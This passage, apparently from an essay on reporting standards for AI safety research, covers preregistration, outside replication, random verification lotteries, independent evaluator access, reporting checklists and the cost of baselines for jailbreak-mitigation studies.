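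The plan also required them to stop and revalidate their coding if agreement between two people on which model each paper mainly tested fell below 0.80. An early calculation put agreement at 0.896, so they continued, but they later put it at 0.681. Without a public plan, readers could not have known that the result missed the required level.

A registered prediction can also be too easy to confirm. One of Gringras and Salahshoor's main tests was whether the typical paper's model was behind the best one available by any amount. They admit that with more than 12,000 papers this test was almost certain to succeed, and they rely on the size of the gap instead. A mitigation paper that registered only the prediction "the success rate will fall" would have the same problem.

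Researchers looking for new attacks can't list them all beforehand, but they can register how many hours or queries the attackers will have and what will count as a success. Anything they discover outside the plan also belongs in the paper, with a note that it was exploratory.

### Retesting by outsiders

Navaie's code would require independent testing of major safety claims. A paper can meet the standard with a replication by a separate team, an organised outside attempt to break the method, or materials designed for such a test with evidence that others have used them. Replication is the strongest option for a claim about a mitigation's effect, because attackers usually test only the defended system. They can show that a defence fails, but they can't show how much it helped unless they also test the undefended model.

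Repeating every paper's experiments would be too expensive. One of Navaie's proposals is to use a lottery to choose which claims to verify. Suppose a conference picked 5% of mitigation papers at random each year. An author with ten such papers would have about a 40% chance that at least one was chosen. That might be enough to make authors keep their records in order, and the random choice would also give an unbiased estimate of how often published results hold up. Voluntary replications can't provide this because they tend to focus on famous or doubtful results.

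Outsiders can retest a company's own safeguards only if the company gives them access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now has a team with much the same access as Anthropic's own staff. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish all the evidence itself, because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. This arrangement is close to the controlled tier in the NeurIPS proposal, although the company chooses the evaluator.

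With such access, evaluators could ask to send the same dangerous requests to one set of weights with and without the safeguards, a comparison outsiders can't make. A risk assessment may not include this comparison, because it mainly measures how dangerous the released system is. Evaluators would need the company's agreement in advance to run the comparison and publish both rates.

### Do checklists change what authors report?

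Supporters of the new standards cite older ones as precedents. McCaslin and colleagues name CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials, and the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 as reforms that benefited their fields. Vishwarupe and colleagues credit the NeurIPS checklist with better sharing of code and data, and note that other major conferences adopted it. Neither group says how large the improvement was. Wide adoption shows that authors and reviewers will accept a checklist, but they could fill it in without reporting anything new.

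A rise in reporting after a journal adopts a checklist may have other causes. Suppose the share of papers with a baseline rises from 40% to 60% at journals with a checklist, and from 40% to 52% at similar journals without one. The checklist can then account for only 8 of the 20 points. This problem applies to AI research, where reporting was already improving slowly before journals could have adopted VERSIO-AI. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028 and acknowledge that linking any change to the checklist would need a separate study.

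A large conference could test whether a checklist question about baselines leads more authors to report them. It could include the question in the submission form for a random half of 400 mitigation papers. If 75% of those papers reported a baseline, compared with 60% of the others, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24. The trial would measure only what authors report. To learn whether the checklist also made the results more reliable, researchers would have to repeat experiments from both groups.

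### Cost, dangerous details and box-ticking

Writing down the details takes little time. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that most authors would need minutes to establish that the questions don't apply to them, and that those to whom they do apply would need several hours. Running the experiments is more expensive, but often not by much. In the rewritten claim, the baseline for harmful requests needs 4,000 responses, which would cost $20 at 500 tokens each and $10 per million tokens. Two people who each spent three minutes on each of the 168 successes would need about 17 hours between them. Careful labelling is therefore likely to cost more than running the baseline, unless the safeguard requires another training run or an expensive attack.

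A student with a small budget may not be able to pay for an outside replication, and strict rules could leave safety research to the richest companies. Navaie's approach of asking less of exploratory work seems right, as long as anyone who claims an effect must still report a baseline. An author who can't afford a baseline can still publish a level claim.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as working jailbreak prompts or the harmful answers they produce. McCaslin and colleagues allow a company to leave out sensitive information if it gives the details to an independent body and includes that body's statement in the report. Navaie adds a procedure to stop authors from using danger as an excuse to withhold details. A committee with at least one outside expert would record who might misuse the material, how likely and how serious that would be, and when to reconsider the decision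 to withhold it. Its members would sign a public log by name. The procedure would rarely be needed for a success rate, a model version or a temperature, which give an attacker little help.

The hardest problem to prevent is box-ticking, where authors satisfy the wording of a rule without making their claims easier to check. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by avoiding vague criteria. For example, they would ask whether a report states the question-writers' experience rather than whether it describes how the test was developed. Clear rules can still conflict, as they do in VERSIO-AI, where the article and the separate specification give different grounds for rejecting a paper. A paper that stated the model version and test date but not the reasoning mode would pass under one and fail under the other. Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled the two.

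Even a complete entry can be wrong. In one claim from their fictional example, Vishwarupe and colleagues write that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% before training to 94% after. The claim also names a public test set and gives the difference and a 95% interval. "Reduces" should be "raises", and a reader can correct it at once because the claim gives both rates.
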